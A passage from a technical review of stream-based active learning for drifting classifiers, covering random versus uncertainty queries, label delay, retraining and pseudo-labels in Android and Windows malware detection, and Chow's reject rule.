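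The threshold needs a separate check to enforce the budget. Whenever the share of labelled inputs has reached the budget, this check blocks all queries and leaves the threshold unchanged. A step up and a step down nearly cancel, so the threshold settles where the rule queries about half of the inputs it considers. With a budget of 10%, the check therefore blocks about 80% of inputs, however uncertain they are, and the threshold selects half of the remaining 20%. Ranking a stored batch is much more selective because it takes the most uncertain 10% of all inputs.

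The last two strategies select inputs partly at random. In *Source code for skactiveml.stream._uncertainty_zliobaite*, part of the open-source Python library scikit-activeml, the randomised version multiplies the threshold by a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 1. With a threshold of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an input with confidence 0.95 has about a 1% chance of being selected, and one with confidence 1 has about a 0.2% chance. The randomised threshold therefore selects inputs least often where the classifier is most confident. The random part of the split stream treats all inputs alike, which matters for drift that uncertainty sampling misses.

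### Drift where the classifier is confident

Žliobaitė and colleagues added random queries because errors far from the decision boundary can persist, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a spam filter reduces every message to a number $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Messages above 0.5 are spam, and the filter's probability of spam is $x$, so it classifies all of them correctly. It handles 1,000 messages a day, and people can label 50. The query rule requests labels only when the probability of the more likely class is below a fixed threshold of 0.70, which limits it to messages between 0.3 and 0.7.

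Then spammers learn to imitate one kind of ordinary message, and the correct label flips to spam for every $x$ between 0.05 and 0.15. The filter now gets 10% of messages wrong. Its confidence in that region is between 85% and 95%, so the query rule never selects those messages for labelling. After a month people have supplied 1,500 labels, all for messages between 0.3 and 0.7 and all matching the filter's predictions. Retraining on them changes nothing. Anyone who used them to test the filter would measure its accuracy as 100%, when it is actually 90%. A variable threshold would hardly do better. It would settle near 0.75, because half of all messages have a confidence below that, and with small steps it would seldom reach 0.85.

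Now let the filter spend a tenth of its labels, five a day, on messages chosen at random. Let $q$ be the share of the stream that people label at random and $r$ the share that falls in the changed region. Each message then has a probability $qr$ of being both, so the expected number of messages until the first useful label is

$$\frac{1}{qr}=\frac{1}{0.005\times0.1}=2{,}000,$$

which is two days. The probability of at least one such label after $n$ messages is $1-(1-qr)^n$, and it reaches 95% after about 6,000 messages, or six days.

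One label is rarely enough. It could be an exception or a mistake, and a single example won't change most classifiers' predictions across a whole region. Ten random labels from the region would take 20 days on average to collect, but random queries only have to supply the first few. Once those have lowered the filter's confidence in the region below 0.70, uncertainty sampling begins to query it too, drawing on the other 45 labels a day.

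Small regions take much longer to find. If the flip affects one message in a thousand, the expected wait is 200 days. However, a small region also causes fewer errors per day, so the expected number of misclassified messages up to the first discovery is $r\times\frac{1}{qr}=\frac1q$, or 200, whatever the size of the region. Developers can use this to choose the random share. If they can tolerate only 50 such errors on average, they need to label 2% of the stream at random. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is a poor assumption if the rare errors are the dangerous ones.

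Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, go further and request more labels near past errors. They divide the range of possible inputs into a grid and spend part of the labelling budget on exploration, with cells more likely to be sampled the longer they have gone without a label. To spend the rest, the method picks a labelled point with probability proportional to its squared error, then requests a label nearby. If three labelled points had errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, about 98% of these requests would be for labels near the third. In the spam example, the first surprising label would lead to more requests nearby, even while the filter was still confident there. Pyeon and colleagues designed the method for predicting quantities, such as electricity prices, and report that it detects local drift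 with fewer labels than the alternatives they tried. They expect it to extend to classification.

### Random queries on real traffic

In the 2014 experiments, the strategies reacted well to unexpected changes anywhere in the input space, which was good evidence for adding randomness to uncertainty sampling. A recent study suggests that when labels are few, random sampling alone can do better than uncertainty sampling alone.

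Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, trained a random forest to recognise 21 types of connected device, such as cameras and smart speakers, from their network traffic. They trained it on the last three months of 2021 and tested it on traffic from 2022 and 2023. Each week they labelled 0.1% of the traffic, about 33 connections, and retrained the classifier. The F1 averaged over device types was 0.897 when they chose connections at random and 0.885 when they chose those the classifier was least confident about. The random result varied by only about 0.004 between repeated runs, so the difference is probably real, at least on this dataset.

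Some of that gap may come from a lack of variety in the labelled connections. With 33 labels and 21 device types, the least confident connections could easily come from a few devices. A version that applied the budget to each predicted type separately reached 0.891, though it used 23% more labels.

Azizi and colleagues also labelled only the connections that a drift detector had flagged as unusual. This gave an F1 of 0.917, against 0.965 for random connections. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the random version labelled 10.2% of the traffic and the detector version only 2.7%. However, when one smart speaker's traffic changed in several ways, the flagged connections covered only some of the changes. The speaker's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.45 in the week from 30 July 2022, and was 0.39 the following week, after retraining.

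### When to ask

Azizi and colleagues used their detector only to set the number of labels each week, and chose the connections to label at random. If the detector flags half as many connections as in the week with the most flags so far, people label half as many as the budget allows. With this scheme, people labelled 0.083% of the traffic instead of 0.1%, and F1 was 0.893 instead of 0.897.

It is less clear that the timing helped. For comparison, Azizi and colleagues drew each week's rate at random, which averaged 0.05% and gave an F1 of 0.880. Linear interpolation between that result and the full-budget result gives an estimated F1 of about 0.891 for a steady rate of 0.083%. The detector's F1 was 0.002 higher than this estimate, a difference well within the variation between runs.

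The evidence for timing is stronger in Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*. They worked with image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves in use. After each batch of 64 images, a small update makes the network's predictions more confident, without any labels. Over a long stream the errors from these updates can build up, and an occasional label corrects them. Earlier methods asked for at least one label in every batch. WISE-ATTA asks in only a fraction $r$ of the batches, for one label each time:

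1. Count the images in the batch on which the network is confident, meaning that the entropy is below a fixed limit.
2. Compare this count with those of the last 250 batches, and ask only if it is in the top share $\tilde r$.
3. Before each decision, set $\tilde r=r+(rt-u)/50$, where $t$ is the number of batches so far and $u$ the number of labels used.
4. In a chosen batch, label the image whose prediction differs most from that of a running average of the network's recent versions.

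The third step spreads the label budget over a stream of unknown length. Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and the method has used 60 labels in 100 batches, ten more than planned. Then $\tilde r$ drops to $0.5-10/50=0.3$, and only batches in the top 30% qualify. If the method falls more than one label behind the plan, it requests a label regardless of the count.

The first step reverses uncertainty sampling by favouring batches on which the network is mostly confident. Huzaifa and colleagues argue that a single label reliably corrects a network only if the network already performs fairly well on the current images. In their tests, choosing batches this way gave an error rate 0.8 percentage points lower than choosing them by average entropy.

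WISE-ATTA had a lower average error than evenly spaced labels on drawings, paintings and sketches of objects that the networks had learned from photographs. With one label for every two batches, the error was about 54.6% for WISE-ATTA and 55.4% for even spacing. With one label for every five batches, it was 55.7% for WISE-ATTA and 58.0% for even spacing. Timing thus mattered more when labels were scarcer, and WISE-ATTA's error with one label for every five batches was almost as low as that of even spacing with two and a half times as many labels. WISE-ATTA used more of its labels early in the stream, when the new kind of image was least familiar.

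These streams were simple in that each batch contained mostly one kind of shift. Like the spam filter, the method can also miss confident errors. If a network is consistently confident and wrong about an image, its prediction doesn't change, so the fourth step is unlikely to select that image.

### Very few labels, and labels with prices

A handful of labels is too few to retrain a model, but it may be enough to choose among existing ones. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (Goebel, Solow and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in vineyards, where growers can typically take only two to five measurements of cold hardiness per season. The method takes a weighted average of several existing predictors' outputs. After each measurement, it multiplies each predictor's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that predictor's error and $\eta$ is the learning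 rate. If two equally weighted predictors have errors of 0.2 and 1.2 and $\eta$ is 1, their shares of the total weight become 73% and 27% after one label.

The method divides the season into equal segments, one per label, and measures once in each, trying to choose the day when the predictors disagree most. The textbook rule for such choices, the secretary algorithm, lets the first 37% of a segment pass, then selects the first day with more disagreement than every earlier day, or the last day if there is none. In a 45-day segment, about 17 days pass before a day can be selected. If disagreement peaks during those 17 days, no later day can exceed it, so the measurement happens on day 45, even if it provides little information.

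Goebel and colleagues use old weather records to avoid some of this waste. They run the predictors on past seasons, which requires no labels, to learn how much disagreement to expect at each time of year. In tests on simulated crops and real grape data, their approach did better than both evenly spaced measurements and methods that ignore past seasons. The approach depends on seasons resembling one another, so it would probably help less against attackers who keep changing their tactics.

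Labels can also differ in price. *QueryMarket* (Huang and Pinson, 2026) simulates a buyer who receives a small income at every step. The buyer purchases a label only if the input is among the most uncertain 15% of recent ones, the expected information is worth the price, and the buyer can afford it. Older labels gradually lose weight, so uncertainty about a kind of input grows again if the buyer has not bought labels for it recently. Class probabilities do not become less certain in this way, which is why the spam filter could stay confident forever.

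Huang and Pinson tested the rule on forecasts of solar power. When sellers set the prices, it bought 458 labels for £46 and had a lower final error than random buying, which got 456 labels for about the same money. But the rule did worse than unselective buying in an artificial test where the buyer paid whatever the label seemed to be worth. It bought 79 labels for £102, while a buyer who took every affordable label got 17,000 for £10 and had the lowest error. The models in this study and the vineyard one predict quantities, so the results are weak evidence about classifiers, though the buying and timing rules could work for classifiers too.

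### Labels that arrive late

All of these rules assume that labels arrive immediately, which is seldom true when people do the labelling. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) notes that this assumption is the most common one in active learning. It also warns that, when delays are long, methods that detect drift from the queried labels may have no recent labels to use.

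In the spam example, suppose each answer takes a week. The filter still requests its first label from the flipped region after two days on average, but the answer arrives on day nine, by which time the filter has misclassified about 900 messages instead of 200. During that week, uncertainty sampling requests 315 more labels near the old boundary. The week's 35 random queries will include three or four from the flipped region, so more labels from that region arrive soon after the first.

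A delay also brings back the problem of near-duplicates, because ten copies of a new adware app may arrive and all be selected before the first label comes back. One remedy is to estimate the outstanding labels. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes a method that takes a vote among the nearest labelled neighbours, weighted by when their labels arrived. Such pseudo-labels can reduce repeated queries, but they are least reliable under concept shift. All the neighbours in the flipped region still have their old labels, so the vote would repeat the filter's mistake.

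Another approach is to learn from the newest inputs without labels. Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, tested this for classifiers that train continuously on a stream whose labels arrive a fixed number of steps late. Accuracy fell significantly as the delay grew. To their surprise, advanced methods that also trained on the newer, unlabelled inputs did no better than training on the late labels alone. Training on the stored, labelled examples that most resembled the newest inputs recovered the accuracy of a classifier whose labels arrive without delay. This method presumably needs stored examples whose labels are still correct, so it should suit covariate shift better than concept shift.

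Late labels can be worse than no labels. Huzaifa and colleagues delayed every label by up to 200 batches, with one label for every two batches. The error on sketches rose only from 64.6% to 66.2% for a ResNet-50, an older type of network, but from 58.0% to 93.0% for a vision transformer, a newer type. With a delay of just 50 batches, the transformer's error was 67.9%, slightly worse than the 66.8% it had with no labels.

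The labels were still correct, because what a sketch depicts does not change over time. Huzaifa and colleagues think the network has changed too much since the query for the correction to fit. That danger is specific to classifiers that update after every batch. Unless the correct answer has changed in the meantime, a detector that developers retrain each month on all its labels should suffer less, because a late label joins the training set a month later.

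## Retraining on the chosen labels and what it gains

Analysts' labels affect the classifier only after developers retrain it on them, and how they retrain it can matter as much as the query rule. They must decide whether to train a new model from scratch or continue training last month's, and how many old examples to keep.

### Starting again or continuing

A neural network begins with random weights, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss on the training examples. In a cold start, developers discard last month's weights and train a new network on the old and new labels together. In a warm start, they continue training from last month's weights on the same combined set.

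Chen and colleagues found that warm starts worked better for neural networks that detect Android malware. They attribute this to the small number of new labels. If developers start with 30,000 apps and then label 5% of each month's new ones, the new labels make up less than 1% of the training set.

A rough calculation shows how a warm start compensates for the small number of new apps. With the usual loss, an example's influence on a training step depends on the gap between the predicted probability and the correct label. In a cold start, every app begins with a probability near 0.5, so 50 new apps among 30,000 old ones have about 0.2% of the total influence. A network already trained on the old apps might be off by only about 0.01 on each of them, but give a new kind of malware a probability of 0.05, a gap of 0.95. If all 50 new apps are like that, their gaps add up to 47.5, against 300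 for the old apps, which gives the new apps about 14% of the total influence.

The starting point for training can affect the result only for some classifiers. A linear support vector machine (SVM), the kind of classifier Drebin uses, has a single best set of weights for a given training set, so training that runs to completion gives the same result from any starting point. Neural networks can end up with many different sets of weights, and their training usually stops after a fixed number of passes through the data.

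Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of start with two network designs, two datasets and four label budgets. The warm start had the higher F1 in 11 of the 16 comparisons. For one design, on apps from 2020 and 2021, its F1 was 0.097 higher with 100 labels a month but 0.099 lower with 400. Differences that large in opposite directions suggest that chance plays a big part, so developers should probably test both kinds of start on their own data.

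### How much of the past to keep

Developers can retrain on every labelled example or use a sliding window, which drops the oldest ones. Minnei and colleagues say a window keeps retraining manageable and prevents old examples from vastly outnumbering new ones. They kept every example in their own experiments because their datasets were small enough. An antivirus company may not be able to do the same, since it can receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day.

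Old labels that outnumber the new ones do the most harm under concept shift. Suppose the training set contains 200 harmless apps with a certain feature pattern, and a new malware family starts to imitate them. Analysts find and label ten of the malicious apps each month. A classifier that learns the observed frequencies would give the pattern a malware probability of about 5% after the first month and would take 20 months to reach 50%. Counting each new label 20 times would bring it to 50% in the first month. The old labels do less harm under covariate shift, because when new malware has features that no old app had, the weights of those features depend only on the new labels.

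Using a window also has drawbacks. Most query rules pick apps that are unusual or that the classifier is unsure about, so a window that contained only queried apps would lack ordinary ones and misrepresent how common malware is. The classifier may also stop detecting old malware, which sometimes returns to circulation.

In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) report results that suggest old data do not always harm a detector. They built AURORA, a framework for testing how far a detector's confidence can be trusted as data drift, and ran it on the two datasets that Chen and colleagues had used. One detector they tested was DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. It started with a full year of labelled apps, about 30,000 in the older dataset and 45,000 in the newer one, so 50 new labels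 a month were less than 0.2% of either training set. Yet with 50 labels a month, its average F1 was 0.90 on the older dataset and only 0.54 on the newer one. With 400 labels a month, it was 0.93 and 0.70.

The ratio of old to new labels therefore can't be the whole explanation. The datasets differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that in the newer dataset, the first year's apps were a poorer guide to later ones. Dropping old data should help little where they still describe new apps well. Developers can check this without new labels by training on different amounts of history and comparing the results on the latest labelled months.

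### What 50 to 400 labels a month gained

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the initial classifier on 30,533 apps from 2012, used the first half of 2013 to choose settings, and tested month by month from July 2013 to December 2018. In a second, shorter experiment, they trained on apps from 2019 and tested from July 2020 to December 2021. About a tenth of the apps in both experiments were malicious.

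The table compares their method with a linear SVM using uncertainty sampling, which was usually the best of the earlier methods. Their method combines a new kind of network with the pseudo-loss score.

| Test period | Labels a month | Malware missed, SVM | Malware missed, pseudo-loss | F1, SVM | F1, pseudo-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 0.877 | 0.892 |
| 2013–2018 | 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 0.884 | 0.904 |
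| 2013–2018 | 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 0.885 | 0.927 |
| 2013–2018 | 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| 2020–2021 | 50 | 48.8% | 27.7% | 0.634 | 0.799 |
| 2020–2021 | 100 | 43.1% | 27.4% | 0.683 | 0.801 |
| 2020–2021 | 200 | 40.3% | 27.7% | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| 2020–2021 | 400 | 34.7% | 21.5% | 0.741 | 0.858 |

Both methods misclassified fewer than 1% of harmless apps throughout. On the older dataset, a classifier that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average. Labelling 50 apps a month, about 1% of the new ones, cut that to 17% even with the SVM. Labelling 400 a month cut it only to 13%. On the newer dataset, the SVM still missed almost half of the malware with 50 labels a month.

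Chen and colleagues say their method reduces labelling effort eightfold, because it reached an F1 of 0.892 with 50 labels a month, while the best earlier method needed 400 to reach 0.893. That compares two complete systems, not just their query rules. At 200 labels a month, F1 was 0.885 for the SVM, 0.915 for the new network with ordinary uncertainty sampling, and 0.927 for the full method. About 3 of the 4.2 points gained therefore came from the network and only 1.2 from the pseudo-loss score, so someone who adopted the query rule but kept an old detector should not expect an eightfold saving.

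The query rule mattered more in some months than in others. In June 2014 both systems missed every sample of the Mecor ransomware family, which made up 47% of the missed malware. F1 fell to 0.79 for the SVM and 0.83 for the new method. The pseudo-loss score selected some Mecor samples for labelling that month, and F1 was back at 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling with the SVM never selected one, and the SVM's F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. This is presumably a real case of the confident errors in the spam-filter example. A yearly average partly hides such months, which may be the most important ones for users.

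### Apps the classifier had already seen

Some of these gains come from classifying apps whose features match those of an app in the training data, which is easier than detecting new malware. Different apps can have exactly the same features, which makes them identical to the classifier. In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) looked for such matches in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Each month, between 10% and 40% of the test apps in the older dataset, and between 10% and 30% in the newer one, had the same features as an app in the training data.

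This does not break the rule that training data must be older than test data. Repeats also occur in real use, where a detector has to classify them. But a classifier can get them right by memory alone, so a test that includes them overstates how well the classifier handles unfamiliar apps.

Liu and colleagues reran the experiments with the same training and query process, but removed from the test data any app that repeated a training example for any of the methods. Every method was therefore tested on the same apps. On the older dataset, F1 fell by roughly 3 to 5 points for both the SVM and the new method, and the gap between them hardly changed, going from 3.7 points to 3.5 at 200 labels a month.

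The results for the newer dataset changed much more:

| Labels a month | SVM, all apps | SVM, repeats removed | Pseudo-loss, all apps | Pseudo-loss, repeats removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.634 | 0.543 | 0.793 | 0.568 |
| 100 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.795 | 0.649 |
| 200 | 0.702 | 0.618 | 0.794 | 0.681 |
| 400 | 0.741 | 0.664 | 0.842 | 0.737 |

With 50 labels a month, removing repeats cut the new method's F1 lead over the SVM from 15.9 points to 2.5. The new method missed 56% of the remaining malware, and the SVM missed 58%. Removing repeats also changes the share of malware in the test, which affects F1, so Liu and colleagues checked the result with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malware correctly flagged and the share of harmless apps correctly passed. On that measure, the lead still fell from 9.4 points to 0.9, so the changed share of malware doesn't explain the drop.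 The lead probably shrank because a neural network can memorise individual feature lists, whereas a linear classifier has only one weight per feature and can't fit them all.

The new method still had the highest F1 at every budget on both datasets, so the main conclusion of Chen and colleagues holds. Extra labels helped more on unfamiliar apps, where going from 50 to 400 labels a month raised the new method's F1 by 17 points, compared with 5 points on all apps. The comparison is imperfect because larger training sets create more repeats, which slightly changes the set of apps left in the test. Still, it suggests that F1 changed little between 50 and 200 labels in the original results partly because the test included repeats that the classifier already got right.

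Which figures to use depends on what else protects the user. Liu and colleagues argue that simpler tools, such as lists of known malware signatures, can catch repeats, so a classifier is most useful on unfamiliar apps. A company without such tools should use the original figures.

Repeats can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In a second case study, Liu and colleagues compared a random forest with a neural network that analyses the structure of an app's code. Often more than half of the test apps were repeats. The random forest did better on the full test data, but once they removed the repeats, the neural network did better in seven of eight test periods.

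### Eight query rules on the same classifiers

The pseudo-loss results mix the effects of a network and a query rule, but Minnei and colleagues held the classifier fixed while they tested eight query rules: random choice, three kinds of uncertainty sampling (entropy, margin and least-confident), CoreSet, CLUE, BADGE, and the rule that estimates the gain in average precision.

Their Android data consist of 75,000 apps for the first training set and 137,500 for testing, in ten quarterly batches from January 2020 to June 2022. One app in ten is malicious. They give the training years as 2017 to 2021, which overlaps the test period. If those dates are correct, some training apps are newer than some test apps, and the scores are probably too high. The Windows data are 1.5 million files from EMBER, a public collection covering 2017 and 2018, with roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless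 files. The first Windows training set covered a single month, and new batches arrived monthly.

The label budget was 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of each batch. On Android, 1% is about 138 apps a quarter. The F1 scores use a threshold set so that 1% of harmless programs raise a false alarm. This presumably removes the damage from an outdated threshold, so the classifier without retraining may look better here than it would in use.

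The Android figures below are for a linear SVM and the Windows figures for a random forest:

| Query rule | Android 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | Windows 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Random | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.814 | 0.831 | 0.865 |
| Entropy | 0.809 | 0.829 | 0.844 | 0.855 | 0.683 | 0.714 | 0.853 | 0.904 |
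| CoreSet | 0.799 | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.832 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.741 | 0.821 |
| CLUE | 0.826 | 0.842 | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.713 | 0.768 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| BADGE | 0.829 | 0.840 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.865 | 0.903 |
| Average-precision gain | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.851 | 0.860 | – | – | – | – |
| Full relabelling | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.914 |

Margin and least-confident sampling gave the same results as entropy on Android and stayed within 1.5 points of it on Windows.

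With 10% of the labels, the better rules came close to full relabelling or slightly passed it. Minnei and colleagues conclude that active learning can cut labelling by 90%, and the table supports this. The conclusion holds less well for the random forest they also tested on Android. Its F1 was 0.781 without retraining, 0.845 with the best rule at 10%, and 0.861 with full relabelling, so a tenth of the labels still gave four-fifths of the possible gain.

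BADGE scores 0.863 on Android, higher than the 0.854 from labelling everything. The difference could be real, because training on a higher proportion of difficult apps may place the decision boundary better. It could also be chance, since Minnei and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs.

The query rule mattered most when labels were scarce. On Windows, the gap between the best and worst rules was 17 points at a 2% budget and about 8 at 10%. BADGE was the most reliable rule, being the best or nearly the best on both systems at every budget in the table. CoreSet was the worst on Windows at every budget, probably because the most distant inputs are often just odd ones, as noted earlier.

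Minnei and colleagues also measured what retraining repairs. For each feature $j$ they tested whether it was significantly more common or higher in one class, first in the training data and then in the next batch. The indicator $a_j$ is $+1$ if the feature goes with malware, $-1$ if it goes with harmless programs and 0 if there is no significant link. Their stability score over $d$ features is

$$\beta=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Bigl(a_j^{\text{train}}\,a_j^{\text{test}}-\mathbb 1\bigl[\,|a_j^{\text{train}}|+|a_j^{\text{test}}|=1\bigr]\Bigr).$$

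A feature adds 1 if its link stays the same and subtracts 1 if the link reverses, appears or disappears. For example, if five of ten features keep their link, one reverses, two have a link in only one dataset and two have no link in either, the score is $(5-1-2)/10=0.2$.

Classifiers without retraining tended to have the lowest stability and those with full relabelling the highest, with BADGE in between. Across months and methods, the correlation between stability and F1 was 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows. So retraining seems to work partly by replacing outdated links between features and classes. But stability accounted for only about a third of the variation in F1 on Android, and some classifiers with similar stability had quite different F1 scores.

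### Why a small batch can do harm

Several entries in the table show retraining scoring lower than no retraining, even though every label was correct. On Android, labelling a random 1% of apps and retraining lowered F1 from 0.800 to 0.785. CoreSet slightly lowered F1 on Windows at both 1% and 2% budgets, and with the random forest on Android it lowered F1 from 0.781 to 0.756 at a 2% budget.

Minnei and colleagues explain that a very small batch can easily be unrepresentative. It may come almost entirely from the majority class or include many outliers, and retraining on it can move the classifier's decision boundary in the wrong direction. A random 1% sample on Android contains only about 14 malicious apps per quarter, which can't cover all the malware families in circulation.

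Outliers are especially risky for a linear classifier. Suppose CoreSet selects a huge harmless app, with 400 features, that the old classifier scored as malware. To correct that one error, retraining lowers the weights of many of those features, including some that malware also uses. Malicious apps that were just above the threshold may then fall below it.

Such shifts do more harm because the limit on false alarms is strict. An average Android batch has about 12,400 harmless apps, and a 1% limit puts the threshold near the 124th highest score among them. If retraining raises the scores of a few dozen harmless apps above that level, the threshold has to rise too, and the classifier misses more malware. Most of the losses were only a point or two, and some may be due to chance. A developer can guard against them by testing the retrained classifier on recent labelled apps before deploying it,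 though such a test is weak with only 14 malicious apps a quarter.

Entropy-based uncertainty sampling failed differently on Windows. It improved on no retraining at every budget, but with 1% of files labelled its F1 was 0.683, compared with 0.767 for random choice. With 5% labelled it did better than random choice, scoring 0.853 against 0.831. The 1% budget must have covered several hundred files in a typical month, so the poor result there was not due to having only a handful of labels.

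The more likely cause is the weak first classifier. It had trained on one month of files, and the share of malware then varied from month to month. EMBER's 2018 files were also chosen differently from its 2017 files, which added a sudden change. Such a classifier makes many errors far from its boundary, where uncertainty sampling doesn't select files. Labelling random files reveals those errors and shows the current mix of classes. Once the classifier is roughly right, labels near the boundary become more useful. This fits Cui and Lu's theoretical result that too few random labels at the start lead to uninformative queries later. BADGE avoided the problem, with 0.783 at 1%, presumably because it spreads out its choices.

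Random choice also did slightly better than uncertainty sampling in Azizi and colleagues' study of network traffic, where people labelled only 0.1% of the connections. The traffic came from ordinary devices, not from programs designed to evade detection, so the Windows result is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset. When very few inputs can be labelled, it seems unwise to choose only uncertain ones.

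### A stream where 400 labels a month were not enough

Tests by Herzog and colleagues on more recent apps are much less encouraging than the results so far, which might suggest that labelling a tenth of new inputs is enough to stop the decline. They used Hypercube, a dataset of Android apps from 2021 to 2024 that Chow and colleagues built to avoid the biases of earlier collections. All its apps come from a single market, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising where an app came from. An app counts as malware if two or more antivirus engines flag it, so the dataset probably includes more doubtful cases than the older ones do.

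Herzog and colleagues trained ten detectors on 67,953 labelled apps from 2021 and then gave each one 400 new labels a month. Over the 30 months to December 2024, each detector's average F1 was between 0.27 and 0.44. Every detector got worse, by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month, and this held in all five runs. The labelling budget was fairly large, averaging 12% of new apps and rising from about 7% to over 20% as fewer apps arrived each month.

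More labels helped. The best detector, DRMD, had an average F1 of 0.33 with 50 labels a month, 0.36 with 100, 0.40 with 200 and 0.44 with 400, although the last figure comes from a separate set of runs. No retraining method was clearly better than the others. DRMD continued from its old weights and used the full history. DeepDrebin, which used at most the latest 5,000 labelled apps, reached 0.38, as did a random forest rebuilt each month from all the labels.

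On older datasets, by contrast, the detectors mostly held steady or improved with the same kind of monthly updates. On the 2012–2018 apps that Chen and colleagues used, F1 trended up or down by at most about 0.1 points a month.

The comparison includes neither a classifier without updates nor one with full relabelling, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline on Hypercube better labelling could have prevented. If F1 falls below 0.5 even with full relabelling, the features are probably the problem, and no query rule will fix it. If full relabelling prevents the decline, the query rules are selecting the wrong samples to label. Until someone runs that comparison, the claim that a tenth of the labels is enough should cover only the datasets where researchers have shown it.

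### Letting the classifier label its own training data

People can label only a few apps, so developers may let the classifier label others. A pseudo-label is a label that the classifier assigns to an input and then trains on. In the simplest version, developers set a confidence threshold such as 0.95. Apps with a malware probability of at least 0.95 join the training set as malware, those at or below 0.05 join as harmless, and the others stay out.

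When nine apps in ten are harmless, nearly all confident predictions are "harmless", so adding them to the training set makes it more lopsided. A variant uses a different threshold for each class to include more malware.

Minnei and colleagues tested both versions without any human labels after the first training set. They gave pseudo-labels to between 10% and 80% of each batch, using two classifiers on Android and one on Windows. All 24 combinations had a lower F1 than no retraining. The loss was often small on Android, where the linear SVM fell from 0.800 to about 0.79 with a single threshold. With separate thresholds, it fell to 0.707 when 80% of apps received pseudo-labels, because many harmless apps scored as high as the malware and entered the training set with the wrong label. On Windows, F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.55 and 0.61.

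A correct pseudo-label teaches the classifier little, since it was already confident, while a wrong one reinforces an error. The spam filter from the previous section misclassified 100 messages a day with a confidence between 85% and 95%. With a pseudo-label threshold of 0.85, all 100 would enter the training set each day as ordinary mail. Five random human labels a day would supply one correction every two days on average, so there would be 200 wrong pseudo-labels for every correction. Retraining would make the filter more confident in its mistake, so uncertainty sampling would be even less likely to find it.

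DroidEvolver, an earlier Android malware detector, combined several classifiers and updated them using only pseudo-labels, which were its own predictions, so that nobody would need to label new apps. According to Chen and colleagues, later work found that this quickly led to self-poisoning, in which wrong pseudo-labels degrade the classifiers trained on them. A revised version, DroidEvolver++, has stricter rules for assigning pseudo-labels and adjusts its detection thresholds over time.

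A few human labels can change the outcome. Minnei and colleagues combined the two methods in this order:

1. A query rule selects a small part of the new batch, and analysts label it.
2. The developers retrain the classifier on the old data and these labels.
3. The retrained classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the remaining inputs on which it is most confident.
4. The developers retrain again on everything.

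The order matters because the second step corrects some of the classifier's errors before the classifier labels anything itself. When people labelled 1% of the Android apps, the best combination was BADGE plus pseudo-labels for 20% of the batch. When they labelled 2% of the Windows apps, it was BADGE plus pseudo-labels for 10%. Both combinations did better on average than BADGE alone and came closer to full relabelling, although the Windows one was slightly worse in some months. The advantage faded when people labelled more apps, because human labels alone were nearly enough and wrong pseudo-labels cancelled out the remaining gain.

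This evidence for pseudo-labels is weaker than the evidence against them from the 24 failures. Minnei and colleagues tried two versions and four amounts of pseudo-labels and reported the combination with the highest F1 on the test data, so some of that advantage is probably luck. A developer who had to choose the settings in advance, from earlier months, would likely gain less. The best amounts were among the smallest they tried, so anyone who uses pseudo-labels should probably use few.

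## How a reject option decides

A reject option withholds some of a classifier's predictions but, unlike retraining, does not change the classifier to reduce its errors. A detector that misclassifies a new malware family as harmless will keep doing so however many apps it rejects, and any gain comes from the people who examine the quarantined apps. The benefit therefore depends on withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong and on how many of them people can review.

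### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher who studied machines that read printed characters. Chow's 1970 paper on it, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), treats rejection as a question of cost. Suppose a correct prediction costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs $d$. Let $p_{\max}$ be the probability of the most likely class. Predicting that class is wrong with probability $1-p_{\max}$, so its expected cost is $1-p_{\max}$, and predicting any other class would cost at least as much. Rejecting costs $d$ whatever the correct label is. The classifier should therefore reject when

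$$1-p_{\max}>d,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p_{\max}<1-d .$$

Taking the cheaper option for each input also gives the lowest total cost. If a wrong verdict costs a company £50 and an analyst's review costs £5, then $d$ is 0.1 and the classifier should reject every prediction with a probability below 0.9. With two classes, $p_{\max}$ is never below 0.5, so if $d$ is above 0.5, even a guess costs less on average than a review, and the classifier never rejects anything.

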